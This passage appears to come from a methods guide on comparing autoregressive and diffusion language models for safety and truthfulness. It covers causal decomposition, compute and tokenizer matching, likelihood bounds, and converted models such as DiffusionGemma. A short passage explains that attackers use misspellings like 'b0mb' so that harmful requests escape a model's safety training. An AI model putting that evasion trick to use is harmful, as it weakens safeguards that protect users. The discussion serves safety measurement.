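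Testers can adjust for a mediator without meaning to. Throwing out answers of fewer than 50 words adjusts for length, and so does analysing only the requests on which both models wrote a full reply. Smit and colleagues add that adjusting for a consequence of a mediator partly adjusts for the mediator. For example, choosing two models because they have similar benchmark scores partly adjusts for capability, because the scores are a consequence of capability.

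### When to match a mediator anyway

Researchers can have good reasons to estimate a direct effect, which is the effect that remains when a mediator is held constant. For example, they may suspect that diffusion models look safe only because they are still weak, and that the advantage will disappear as the models improve. They can address that suspicion by comparing models at equal capability, but not by estimating the total effect for today's models.

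*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) distinguishes two kinds of direct effect with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The controlled direct effect is the effect of the drug when every patient takes the same fixed dose of aspirin. The natural direct effect is the effect of the drug when each patient takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. A manufacturer that plans to eliminate this side effect needs to know the natural direct effect.

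A company that will cap every answer at 300 tokens wants the controlled effect at that cap. If it instead plans to retrain its diffusion model to match its AR model's answer lengths, it wants the natural effect, in which each answer is as long as the AR model's would have been for the same request.

Pearl notes that the natural effect is hard to measure in people, because it would mean testing the same person with and without the treatment. Language models are easier to work with, since a tester can send the same request to both models. With a plain masked diffusion model, the tester can also set the length to that of the AR model's answer. This is better than sorting finished answers by length, because the tester determines the length instead of the difficulty of the request. However, the model may pad its answer if it has too much space or break off if it has too little.

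### Splitting the gap between weights and decoder

The weights claim and the decoder claim can be put in a single notation. Let $Y(w,d)$ be the safety score of the text that weights $w$ produce with decoder $d$. Here it will be the percentage of harmful requests that do not draw a harmful answer, so higher is safer. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses the same form, $Y(z,m)$, for any two factors that an experimenter can set separately. The usual comparison of an AR model with a diffusion model changes both factors at once:

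$$G = Y(w_{AR},d_{AR}) - Y(w_{diff},d_{diff})$$

Some diffusion models can also write from left to right, which gives a third score, $Y(w_{diff},d_{AR})$. Subtracting this score and adding it back leaves the total unchanged but splits it in two:

$$G = \underbrace{Y(w_{AR},d_{AR}) - Y(w_{diff},d_{AR})}_{\text{weights part}} + \underbrace{Y(w_{diff},d_{AR}) - Y(w_{diff},d_{diff})}_{\text{decoder part}}$$

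Each part of the gap comes from changing only one thing, either the weights or the decoder. Suppose the scores are 70 for the AR model, 76 for the diffusion weights decoded from left to right, and 82 for the diffusion model as normally used. The weights part is 70 − 76 = −6, and the decoder part is 76 − 82 = −6. The total gap is −12, so the diffusion model is 12 points safer.

It would be natural to conclude that weights and decoder each account for half of the improvement. But that depends on a fourth score, $Y(w_{AR},d_{diff})$, for AR weights run with a diffusion decoder. The interaction is the amount by which the decoder's effect differs between the two sets of weights:

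$$I = [Y(w_{diff},d_{diff}) - Y(w_{diff},d_{AR})] - [Y(w_{AR},d_{diff}) - Y(w_{AR},d_{AR})]$$

The three scores above are compatible with very different values of the fourth:

| Fourth score | Gain from the diffusion decoder on AR weights | Gain on diffusion weights | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 76 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 82 | 12 | 6 | −6 |

If the fourth score is 70, the decoder helps only weights that have had diffusion training. If it is 82, the decoder alone raises the AR model to 82, and diffusion training adds nothing further. Only a fourth score of 76 gives an even split regardless of which factor changes first.

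In practice this score is usually missing. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* states that the model could not denoise text at all before its diffusion training. A tester could still run the diffusion decoder on the original Gemma 4 weights, but the output would be harmless gibberish, so the score would be close to 100 and the formula would give a large, meaningless interaction.

The effect of changing the decoder may depend on the weights. Partway through training, DiffusionGemma often repeated the same tokens when its developers limited it to 48 denoising steps, and it kept improving as they raised the limit to 192. The finished model works well with 48 steps and gains little from more, so the same change of decoder had very different effects on two versions of one model. An experimenter with three scores should therefore report the decoder's part of the difference as an effect on the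 diffusion weights only.

The decoder part includes two changes. Switching DiffusionGemma to left-to-right decoding changes the order in which it generates tokens, and also stops each token from drawing on later ones in its block.

### Four designs

The weights part has a weakness of its own. If the diffusion weights come from conversion, they have had further training that the AR weights have not, and any further training might change how a model responds to harmful requests. How well an experimenter can deal with this depends on the design. Four are in use or within reach, listed here from cheapest to most expensive:

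| Design | Cost | What an experimenter can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models as found | Running two models | Which of the two releases is safer | Why |
| One set of weights, two decoders | Running one model twice | The decoder's effect on those weights | Whether diffusion training changed the weights |
| Conversion with a control arm | Further training of two copies | The effect of diffusion training on weights that began as AR | The effect of diffusion training from the start |
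| Paired training from scratch | Two complete training runs | The total effect of the paradigm, for that data and budget | Whether it holds for larger models |

**Released models as found.** Guo and Tan used this design to study hallucination. They paired LLaDA with LLaMA 3, which is similar in size and structure, and Dream with its AR original, Qwen2.5. They tested mainly the versions without instruction training, to avoid differences in post-training. They write that any difference between Dream and Qwen2.5 comes primarily from the diffusion process, but also acknowledge that even the lightest conversion changes a model's weights and what it knows. The second statement is safer because they measured the total gap $G$ without the middle score, so they can't say how much of the gap came from the decoder.

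This design is weak for finding causes, but it is right for the product claim, as long as the tester uses the filters and settings that customers get. Matching the two products on anything would only make the test less like real use.

**Running one set of weights with two decoders** takes the fewest resources of any design that isolates a cause, because the training is identical. DiffusionGemma allows this, and so does a family of NVIDIA models trained on next-token prediction and denoising together (Fu, Whalen and colleagues, 2026, *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion*). The main risk is that the developers may have tuned one mode more than the other. DiffusionGemma's final training stage was designed to improve denoising in few steps, so a poor result in left-to-right mode could reflect a lack of tuning. The earlier comparisons of vision models had a similar problem when one training recipe suited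 only one of the two networks.

In a **conversion with a control arm**, the experimenter makes two copies of an AR model and trains both further on the same amount of the same data, one with a diffusion objective and the other with the ordinary next-token objective. The second copy is the control arm, which shows the effect of further training alone. Fu and colleagues ran such a comparison with 25 billion tokens of further training and scored both copies in left-to-right mode, but they measured capability, not safety. Their diffusion copy also kept the next-token objective, so they tested adding denoising to AR training rather than replacing it.

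One option is to train paired models from scratch. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 AR models and 100 diffusion models with the same network design, data and training settings. They changed only which tokens the model could draw on and which it had to predict. They note that the settings came from earlier work on AR models and may have slightly favoured those models. The largest models had 2.5 billion parameters, and the comparison covered prediction error and ordinary language tasks. A safety comparison would also require giving both sets of models the same safety training, and very small models may not learn to refuse reliably.

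In that study, AR models were better at first, but diffusion models overtook them after many passes over the same data. An experimenter who trains one model of each kind therefore learns which is better only at that amount of training. Longer training runs take a lot of compute, especially for diffusion models. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) estimates that block-diffusion designs need between 3.0 and 9.6 times as much compute as an AR model to match it.

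For most teams that want to test the weights claim, conversion with a control arm is the best choice, because it needs far less training than starting from scratch and removes the most obvious alternative explanation for a difference. The team can also measure the decoder part without any more training by running the converted copy under both decoders. If it then replaces $w_{AR}$ in the equation for $G$ with the weights of the control arm, the weights part compares two models that have had the same amount of training.

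## Matching data, compute and tokenizer

Paired training from scratch and conversion with a control arm both require giving two models the same training. But "the same training" can mean several things, and two models that match in one sense can differ by a factor of ten or more in another.

### Ways to count training

A training set contains some number of unique tokens, $U$. Developers often go through it more than once, and each complete pass is called an epoch. After $E$ epochs the model has seen $D = U \times E$ tokens. Researchers measure the computing work in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. For a transformer with $N$ parameters, they usually approximate the total as

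$$C \approx 6ND$$

Wall-clock time is yet another measure, because hardware runs some operations faster than others.

Prabhudesai and colleagues compared the best AR model and the best diffusion model they could train on 100 million unique tokens. The two models had the same training text and almost nothing else in common:

| | Best AR model | Best diffusion model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens | 100 million | 100 million | 1 |
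| Epochs | 50 | 500 | 10 |
| Tokens seen | 5 billion | 50 billion | 10 |
| Parameters (implied by the other figures) | about 145 million | about 415 million | 2.9 |
| Operations | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.24 × 10²⁰ | 29 |

The diffusion model had a lower loss (average negative log probability per token) on text held back from training, at 3.55 against 3.71. But it used 29 times as many operations, so the comparison is fair for a developer with a fixed collection of text and plenty of computing power, but not for one with a fixed computing budget.

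Autoregressive (AR) and masked diffusion models learn different amounts even from a single pass over the same text. An AR model learns from its prediction of every token, whereas a masked diffusion model learns only from its predictions of the masked tokens, which are half of the total on average.

### When diffusion overtakes

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained models of 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters on sets of 25, 50 and 100 million unique tokens of web text, for up to 800 epochs. The AR and diffusion models in each pair differed only in their factorisation. AR models always predict from left to right, while diffusion models learn to predict in many different orders.

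The AR model had a loss of 7.07 and the diffusion model 10.65 after one pass over the text, at the model size that earlier work recommends for that budget. Guessing at random among the 50,257 vocabulary tokens would give 10.82, so the diffusion model had learned almost nothing. With more epochs, the AR models improved and then began to overfit, memorising the training text and getting worse at predicting new text. The diffusion models showed no sign of overfitting.

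From these runs the team estimated how much compute diffusion needs to draw level with AR:

$$C_{\text{crit}}(U) = 2.12 \times 10^{1.956} \times U^{2.174}$$

For 100 million unique tokens this gives about 4.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 11 times what the best AR model used. Doubling the amount of unique text multiplies the threshold by 4.5. LLaDA trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. If nearly all of them were unique, the formula would put the crossover at around 10²⁹ operations, whereas LLaDA's training took around 10²³. The formula is unreliable at 23,000 times the largest data set it was fitted to, but a million-fold gap suggests that this crossover matters little for large diffusion models trained on abundant text.

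Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, used a different method and found a crossover. They trained models of 1 billion parameters on 96 billion tokens in total and varied how many of those tokens were unique. The diffusion model outperformed the autoregressive (AR) model when there were about 0.5 to 1.5 billion unique tokens. With more unique tokens, the AR model was still ahead when training ended. They estimate that diffusion models need over 100 times as many operations as AR models to reach their best performance.

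The crossover also came at different times on different tests. In a larger run on Python code, the diffusion model pulled ahead early on one pair of coding benchmarks and only near the end of training on another. Ni and colleagues suspect this was because only the first pair included worked examples in the prompt. A safety test could have its own crossover point, which an experimenter cannot infer from the loss.

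When text is plentiful and each model sees it once, AR models need much less compute than diffusion models. An earlier paper by Nie and colleagues, *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*, gave masked diffusion models 16 times as much pretraining to match AR models. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* reports a figure of 14 times for masked diffusion and 22 times for a method that starts from random tokens. But in a single-pass experiment, more compute also means more text. In a plain-language account of the study, Prabhudesai asks whether diffusion needs 16 times more compute or 16 times more data. The repeated-data results suggest that much of the extra training can use repeated text.

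### Objections to the crossover

Ni criticised the study by Prabhudesai and colleagues even though his own team had found a similar crossover. On a page titled *Jinjie Ni's Blogs*, he says the study used a problematic diffusion loss and scaling formula, invalid metrics, and settings unfair to autoregressive models.

Later evidence supports the complaint about settings, and it applies to Ni's work as well. Both teams used a weight decay of 0.1. Weight decay pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, which discourages memorising, and 0.1 is a standard value for models that see each text once. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison on 100 million unique tokens with values 8 to 16 times higher. The table gives the loss on held-back text:

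| | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR, weight decay 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, weight decay 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| AR, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

With weak weight decay, the diffusion models do better at every size, as the earlier studies found. With strong weight decay, both kinds of model improve, but the AR models improve more and end up slightly ahead. They also needed only 16 or 32 epochs, while the diffusion runs were set for 500 or 800. Xu and colleagues conclude that poor settings for the AR models largely explain the gap in the earlier work.

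The new comparison is also biased. Xu and colleagues tuned the epochs, learning rate and weight decay for each AR model, but gave the diffusion models the AR models' weight decay and made no other changes to them. Fully tuned diffusion models might do better. The results remove most of the evidence that diffusion models are superior on scarce data, without showing that AR models are better.

The teams also disagree about why diffusion models handle repeated data well. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that hiding some of the input tokens during training did not help AR models, but that training an AR model on 16 different token orders brought it close to diffusion. Ni and colleagues found that hiding 10% of the tokens helped an AR model but left it well behind. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes the benefit mainly to hiding tokens, and reports that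 AR models with dropout and weight decay can equal or beat diffusion. Xu and colleagues trained their well-tuned AR models with a second loss, computed on text with some tokens masked. This lowered the main loss at every size they tried, by about 0.006 for the smallest model and 0.03 for the largest.

That last technique would make a useful extra arm in a safety experiment. An AR model trained on partly masked text shares that part of its training with a diffusion model but still writes from left to right. If it resisted attacks as well as the diffusion model did, masking during training would probably be enough to explain the result, without denoising during generation.

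### The TinyStories comparison

Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained one small model of each kind, taking about two hours per model on a single processor. The data were 50 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each training step used 32 sequences of 512 tokens, and there were 20,000 steps:

$$20{,}000 \times 32 \times 512 = 327{,}680{,}000 \text{ tokens} \approx 6.6 \text{ epochs}$$

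| Step | Epochs | AR loss | Diffusion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.7 | 2.660 | 3.952 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 1.665 | 3.509 |
| 14,000 | 4.6 | 1.589 | 3.491 |
| 20,000 | 6.6 | 1.622 | 3.412 |

The two loss columns measure different things, so only the trend within each column is informative. The AR model was best at step 14,000 and then began to overfit. The diffusion model was still improving at step 20,000, although its loss rose slightly between steps 10,000 and 12,000.

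An experimenter who stops both models at step 14,000 therefore tests the AR model at its best and the diffusion model partway through its training. Stopping both at step 20,000 favours the diffusion model. Stopping each model at its own lowest loss tests both at their best, but gives the diffusion model at least 43% more training. The choice could change which model looks safer. It is better to save both models at several points, run the safety test on each version and report the whole curve.

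The study is too small to settle much. Vicentino used one random seed and one narrow data set, and did not test the models' abilities. The models can only tell children's stories, so they have no refusals to measure. The weight decay was 0.01, a tenth of the value that Xu and colleagues found too weak on other data, which may partly explain why the AR model overfit early.

The diffusion model also had 31.6% more parameters than the AR model, 162.7 million against 123.6 million. Vicentino calls this inherent to diffusion, but Prabhudesai and colleagues used the same network for both kinds of model. The extra 39 million parameters are about what a second vocabulary table for 50,000 tokens would add in a network this wide. The AR model may have used one table for both input and output while the diffusion model had two. That would explain why the diffusion model took only 4.7% longer to train,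 since sharing a table reduces the number of parameters but not the number of operations.

Vicentino found that 99.8% of 1,000 stories from the AR model began with the same word, "Once", while 93.4% of the diffusion model's stories had a unique five-word opening. But the two models ran at different temperatures, and only the diffusion model had a repetition penalty, so the difference in variety may not be due to autoregression versus diffusion.

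### Tokenizers

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. Prabhudesai, Ni, Xu and their colleagues used the GPT-2 tokenizer for both kinds of model in their main comparisons, so their results cannot be due to a difference in tokenizers. Released models often have different tokenizers, as LLaDA and LLaMA 3 do.

To match training data or answer length across tokenizers, an experimenter should count bytes, because the amount of text in a token varies between tokenizers. (A plain English letter is one byte, and some other characters take several.) If one tokenizer averages four bytes per token and another averages five, 100 million tokens of training data is 400 megabytes of text for one model and 500 for the other. A limit of 300 tokens per answer allows the first model about 1,200 letters and the second about 1,500, which matters if longer answers are more often harmful.

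Vocabulary size also affects model size. The 141-million-parameter model of Xu and colleagues has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. It stores 768 numbers for each token in an input table and another 768 in an output table. Together, the two tables contain 77 million parameters, more than half the model. The same network would have about 466 million parameters with a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, like DiffusionGemma's.

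Tokenizers affect safety most directly through unusual spellings. A tokenizer often keeps a common word whole but breaks a misspelled version into fragments, so "bomb" might be one token and "b0mb" three. Attackers use such spellings because the fragments may not resemble anything in the model's safety training. Different tokenizers split words in different places, so an attack might work on one model and fail on another for that reason alone.

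Training on masked text may also help with odd spellings. Xu and colleagues found that where their extra masked loss helped an AR model most, the preceding text often contained rare names, mixed scripts or broken pieces of words. If a diffusion model resists misspelled attacks better than an AR model with a different tokenizer, either the tokenizer or the training could be responsible. An experimenter can separate the two effects by training four models on the same bytes of text, one for each combination of two paradigms and two tokenizers. Comparing a released pair that shares a tokenizer takes less compute.

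### Bits per byte

Tokenizers also distort perplexity, which is $e^{\ell}$ for a loss of $\ell$ per token. A tokenizer with longer tokens splits the text into fewer tokens, but each one is harder to predict. Perplexity can therefore rise even when the model predicts the text as a whole better.

The solution is to divide by a unit that does not depend on the tokenizer. If a text has $n$ tokens, the model's total loss on it is $n\ell$. Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts this to bits, and dividing by the number of bytes, $B$, gives

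$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{n\,\ell}{B \ln 2}$$

Take a text of one million bytes and two models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| Loss per token | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Perplexity | 16.4 | 27.1 |
| Bits per byte | 1.01 | 0.95 |

Model 1 looks much better by perplexity, but Model 2 gives the text a higher probability overall. Bits per byte corrects only the score, and the two models may still have trained on different amounts of text. It also cannot make exact and approximate figures comparable, which is a separate problem with diffusion models.

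### Exact likelihoods and bounds

An AR model can compute the exact probability of a text in one pass. A diffusion model cannot, because too many paths lead to the same text, so researchers instead average the model's prediction loss over many random maskings, with suitable weights. The result, $\mathcal{L}(x)$, is an upper bound on the true loss:

$$-\log p(x) \le \mathcal{L}(x)$$

The true loss may be well below the bound or very close to it. In *Efficient Perplexity Bound and Ratio Matching in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, Haxholli, Gurbuz and colleagues (2025) note that an earlier bound was not guaranteed to be tight, and derive one that was slightly tighter in their experiments.

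An upper bound on a diffusion model's loss can prove that the model predicts text better than an AR model, but not that it predicts text worse. In the study by Prabhudesai and colleagues, the diffusion model's true loss is at most 3.55 and the AR model's exact loss is 3.71, so that diffusion model is better at predicting text than that AR model. In the 257-million-parameter comparison by Xu and colleagues, the diffusion model's bound is 3.48 and the AR model's exact loss is 3.42. The diffusion model's true loss could be above or below 3.42, so Xu and colleagues call the two models comparable.

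This reasoning fails if the formula is not a bound. The MDM-Prime-v2 paper reported that its diffusion model scaled better than AR models, but the developers later withdrew the paper for this reason. *Dependency Breaks Validity of Loss Functions in Masked Diffusion Models* (Chao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains the error with a small example. Suppose the only possible texts are 0000 and 1111. They are equally likely, so no model can average a loss of less than 1 bit per text.

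A standard masked diffusion model predicts each hidden digit separately. When all four are hidden, it gives the correct text a probability of $(1/2)^4$, a loss of 4 bits. Once any digit is visible, the rest are certain and the loss is zero. At masking rate $t$, all four digits are hidden with probability $t^4$, and the usual weight is $1/t$, so the total is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{t} \cdot t^4 \cdot 4 \, dt = 1 \text{ bit}$$

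This is the correct minimum. If the model instead predicts all four digits jointly, it can put all its probability on the two possible texts, so its loss with everything hidden is 1 bit instead of 4. The same formula then gives a quarter of a bit, which is below the true minimum. MDM-Prime had the same fault because it made joint predictions within small groups. When Chao and colleagues correctly recalculated the perplexity bound of one such model, it rose from 13.41 to 39.48. The error affected the model's score but not its ability to generate text.

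Even valid bounds on perplexity are a poor basis for choosing between families of diffusion models. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* finds that perplexity is informative within a family but can mislead across families, because a model with worse perplexity may be faster and more practical to sample from.

### Honesty and calibration tests

Some tests of truthfulness never ask a model to write anything. They give it a question with several possible answers, compute the likelihood of each and count the highest as the model's choice. With a diffusion model the tester usually has only a bound for each answer, and the bounds may not be equally tight. Consider a made-up case with two answers:

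| | True loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| False answer | 8.6 | 9.0 |

The model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer, but the test records the false one. An AR model that assigned the same probabilities would pass.

Calibration tests are even more sensitive. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. In the example, the true losses give the correct answer a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.6})$, or 65%, while the bounds give it 38%. Testers also estimate the bound from a random sample of maskings, so scoring the same answer twice can give different confidence levels.

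The number of epochs also matters. Ni and colleagues tracked an AR model over 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. As it overfitted, its loss on both correct and incorrect answers rose, but the gap between them kept widening, so its accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady or improved. They suggest the model had become overconfident. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore differ in calibration because one saw its training data more often.

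If each answer is a single token, such as an option letter, a masked diffusion model can give its exact probability in one pass, because with only one position hidden there is only one decoding path. Testers who adjust the scores of longer answers for length should divide by bytes, because dividing by tokens can change the ranking when the tokenizers differ.

The most general remedy is to score the models' written answers. A tester can ask each question 100 times and use the share of matching answers as the model's confidence, which works the same way for both paradigms. The MASK benchmark already takes a model's beliefs from its written answers, so it needs no likelihoods. Written answers depend on the temperature and other decoder settings, so the tester must match or vary those settings as well.

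## Models converted from autoregressive weights

Conversion makes much of this matching unnecessary. A converted diffusion model starts from its AR source's weights and normally keeps the source's tokenizer and most of its network design. By comparing the two, a tester can hold the pretraining data constant without access to it. But the extra training can change a model's behaviour, whatever the training objective.

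### From Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma uses Gemma 4's weights for both the encoder and the decoder. Those weights had already been through instruction and safety training. The encoder reads the prompt and any finished blocks from left to right, as Gemma 4 does. The decoder works on the current block of 256 tokens, and each position can attend to all the others in the block. The developers added one small component, with 7.8 million parameters, that feeds the model's latest predictions into the next denoising step.

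The first stage of training was supervised fine-tuning on finished example texts. It worked much like the masked training described earlier, but with random tokens from the vocabulary instead of masks. The model had to recover the original tokens from the damaged block and the clean text before it. It soon answered well without reasoning first, but long chains of reasoning took much more training because the model initially tended to repeat words or loop through the same ideas.

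The second stage combined reinforcement learning with distillation, which trains the model to reproduce good output in fewer denoising steps. On two hard benchmarks, this stage raised the average score by 10 points and the output per step from 5 tokens to nearly 20. The developers adapted the data from Gemma 4's reinforcement learning. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* lists helpfulness, mathematics, coding and instruction-following as examples of what this stage was meant to improve, but not safety.

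Other conversions are much smaller. In *BYOD*, Kuiper and Bagheri (2026) converted four AR models with at most 102 million tokens each. Each conversion took three to four hours on one processor, and they estimate that a typical one costs about $11. They froze the source's weights and trained only small added matrices, a method called LoRA. Dream's conversion used over 5,000 times as many tokens and updated every weight. Converted models can therefore vary greatly in how much they differ from their sources.

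### What conversion keeps and what it may erode

Conversion preserves much of the source model's knowledge. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026) tested DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 on about 30 factual prompts. Gemma 4 answered 97% correctly, and DiffusionGemma answered 93% to 96% correctly in two runs. Each answer changes the score by about three percentage points, so the test can't rule out a moderate difference.

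The effects of safety training can also survive conversion. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) found that diffusion models started from AR weights inherit the neurons involved in their source's refusals. Unsafe behaviour can carry over in the same way, as Kuiper and Bagheri warn about their own models. If a converted model refuses a harmful request, the refusal may therefore come from safety training that its source received before conversion.

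Conversion can also weaken what the source model learned. Fast-dLLM v2 is a diffusion model made from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with about a billion tokens of further training. In tests by Guo and Tan, the source model wrongly refused 18.8% of short factual questions, while Fast-dLLM v2 refused 2.3%. This shows that a fairly short conversion can come with a large change in how often a model refuses. The tests don't measure safety, however, because declining to answer a factual question is different from declining to help with a crime.

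Some methods try to limit such drift. *From Next-Token to Next-Block* (2025) keeps the next-token objective during conversion, at half the weight of the diffusion objective, to keep the model close to its AR behaviour. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) trains the converted model to keep its internal representations close to those of a frozen copy of the source. A tester could convert the same source with and without one of these constraints, then check whether the copy converted without it loses more of the source's refusals.

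### Splitting the gap on AIME 2026

DiffusionGemma can still write from left to right, so testers can split the gap between it and Gemma 4 into the weights part and the decoder part defined earlier. The developers ran AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students with 30 problems a year, with thinking on and with thinking off. With thinking on, the model writes out its reasoning before the answer.

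| AIME 2026 | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, left to right | 88.3 | 80.0 |
| DiffusionGemma, left to right | 84.2 | 57.5 |
| DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | 69.1 | 50.8 |
| Weights part of the gap | 4.1 | 22.5 |
| Decoder part of the gap | 15.1 | 6.7 |
| Total gap | 19.2 | 29.2 |

The decoder accounts for 79% of the gap with thinking on, but the weights account for 77% with thinking off. Switching to left-to-right decoding therefore recovers most of the loss in the first case and less than a quarter in the second. An engineer who saw only the thinking-on results would wrongly conclude that conversion had done little harm to the weights.

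AIME is a small test. One problem is worth 3.3 points, so the weights part with thinking on amounts to little more than a single problem. The developers also published scores for 18 other benchmarks marked out of 100, and the same subtraction works for each of them:

| Benchmark | Weights, thinking on | Decoder, thinking on | Weights, thinking off | Decoder, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 4.1 | 15.1 | 22.5 | 6.7 |
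| GPQA Diamond (science) | 2.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 5.7 | 2.3 | 14.3 | −2.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 0.6 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| Tau2 Retail (customer service) | 10.1 | 3.9 | 18.0 | 3.5 |
| Mean of all 19 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 2.3 |

The average gap is just under nine points in both settings. With thinking on, it divides almost evenly between the weights part and the decoder part, and the decoder part is larger on only nine of the 19 benchmarks. With thinking off, the weights part is nearly three times the decoder part on average, but on HumanEval the decoder part is larger. The AIME result is therefore an extreme case, and the split on one test is a poor guide to the split on another, including a safety test.

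Some of the difference attributed to the decoder comes from a simple fault. On MMMU-Pro, a test with images, DiffusionGemma sometimes failed to mark the end of its reasoning. Its diffusion score was 66.0 with thinking off and only 54.3 with thinking on. The developers noticed the fault too late to fix it. The subtraction counts nine points on this test as an effect of the decoder.

With thinking off, shorter answers may be one reason the change of weights accounts for so much of the difference, since a model that writes less has less room to work through a problem. Across seven benchmarks, including AIME, Gemma 4 wrote 1,816 tokens per answer, while DiffusionGemma wrote 1,025 from left to right and 829 by diffusion. The change of weights therefore accounts for 80% of the shortening. With thinking on, the corresponding lengths are 7,207, 5,184 and 4,001 tokens, and the weights account for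 63%. If long answers are more often harmful, the shortening would affect a safety comparison, and decoding DiffusionGemma from left to right would undo only the smaller part of it.

The weights part may also reflect the lack of left-to-right tuning mentioned earlier, because the main training loss in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* scores only the denoising predictions. The second training stage rewarded good answers, which developers could also do for an AR model. The weights part combines the effects of these training choices with the effect of learning to denoise.

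The fourth score is missing here because Gemma 4's original weights cannot denoise. If we counted it as zero and changed the decoder first, then with thinking on the decoder part would be 88.3 points and the weights part −69.1. These add up to 19.2, but they show only that a model needs diffusion training before it can generate by diffusion.

### Safety results for the two modes

There appears to be no published safety test of DiffusionGemma in both modes. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* has no safety benchmarks in either mode. Engels and colleagues tested how well a monitor can follow the model's reasoning, not how often the model gives harmful answers.

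In the model card, Google writes that DiffusionGemma is much safer than Gemma 3, with few policy violations and few unjustified refusals. The card gives no figures, no separate results for the two decoders and no comparison with Gemma 4, so a reader can't tell from it whether conversion made Gemma 4 more or less safe. The safety statement covers results "across all model sizes", although DiffusionGemma comes in only one size. It closely resembles the statement in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), and Google may have adapted the wording from the earlier model.

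*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports an independently measured attack success rate of 12.3%, plus or minus 4.2 points, for the source model, Gemma 4. The study's two graders usually agreed on whether an answer was a refusal, but barely agreed on whether it was harmful (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A tester should therefore run Gemma 4 and both modes of DiffusionGemma on the same requests with the same grader, rather than run only DiffusionGemma on similar attacks and compare the result with the published rate.

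The same study found that attack success rose by 14.7 points from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. It suggests that the changes needed to add vision may have disturbed the model's safety training. That explanation is untested, but it is a good reason to repeat safety tests after a change as large as conversion.

### The hallucination study

Guo and Tan made the most detailed published comparison of truthfulness in converted and unconverted models, pairing LLaDA with LLaMA 3 and Dream with Qwen2.5. They set the temperature to zero throughout and gave the diffusion models one denoising step per token, the setting most favorable to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions and judged the answers.

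There were three tasks:

- **Short questions.** Each model answered 5,000 factual questions based on Wikipedia, with up to 256 tokens per answer.
- **Long answers.** Each model wrote up to 1,024 tokens in reply to 250 prompts. The judge broke each answer into separate claims and checked them against passages from Wikipedia. Precision is the share of claims that the passages support. Recall measures how close an answer comes to containing 32 supported claims, and F1 combines the two.
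- **Invented names.** Each model described 2,000 animals, plants and medicines that do not exist. The false acceptance rate is the share it treated as real.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaDA-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions: wrongly refused | 28.72% | 21.40% | 18.12% | 26.96% |
| Short questions: hallucination rate | 85.94% | 95.13% | 89.06% | 92.54% |
| Short questions: correct | 10.30% | 3.92% | 9.06% | 6.04% |
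| Long answers: precision | 0.408 | 0.271 | 0.376 | 0.345 |
| Long answers: recall | 0.293 | 0.306 | 0.441 | 0.400 |
| Long answers: F1 | 0.306 | 0.272 | 0.387 | 0.340 |
| Invented names: false acceptance | 73.35% | 87.10% | 94.05% | 98.50% |

The diffusion models did worse on the main measure of every task. In its long answers, LLaDA made slightly more supported claims than LLaMA 3, but also many more unsupported ones.

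The result for Dream on short questions depends on whether refusals are counted in the denominator, because Dream refused more often than Qwen2.5. Dream gave false answers to about 67% of all 5,000 questions and Qwen2.5 to about 73%. Dream therefore gave roughly 290 fewer false answers, but it also gave about 150 fewer correct ones. LLaDA had a higher rate of false answers than LLaMA 3 with either denominator. Over all questions, the rates were about 75% for LLaDA and 61% for LLaMA 3.

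#### More denoising steps

Guo and Tan then ran the long-answer task with 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 denoising steps. With 128 steps, a model has to fill in eight tokens at a time to write 1,024 tokens. LLaDA's F1 stayed at about 0.27 throughout. Dream's F1 rose with each increase and reached 0.340 at 1,024 steps, still below Qwen2.5's 0.387. A tester who used fewer steps to save time would have found a larger gap between Dream and Qwen2.5, the model it was converted from.

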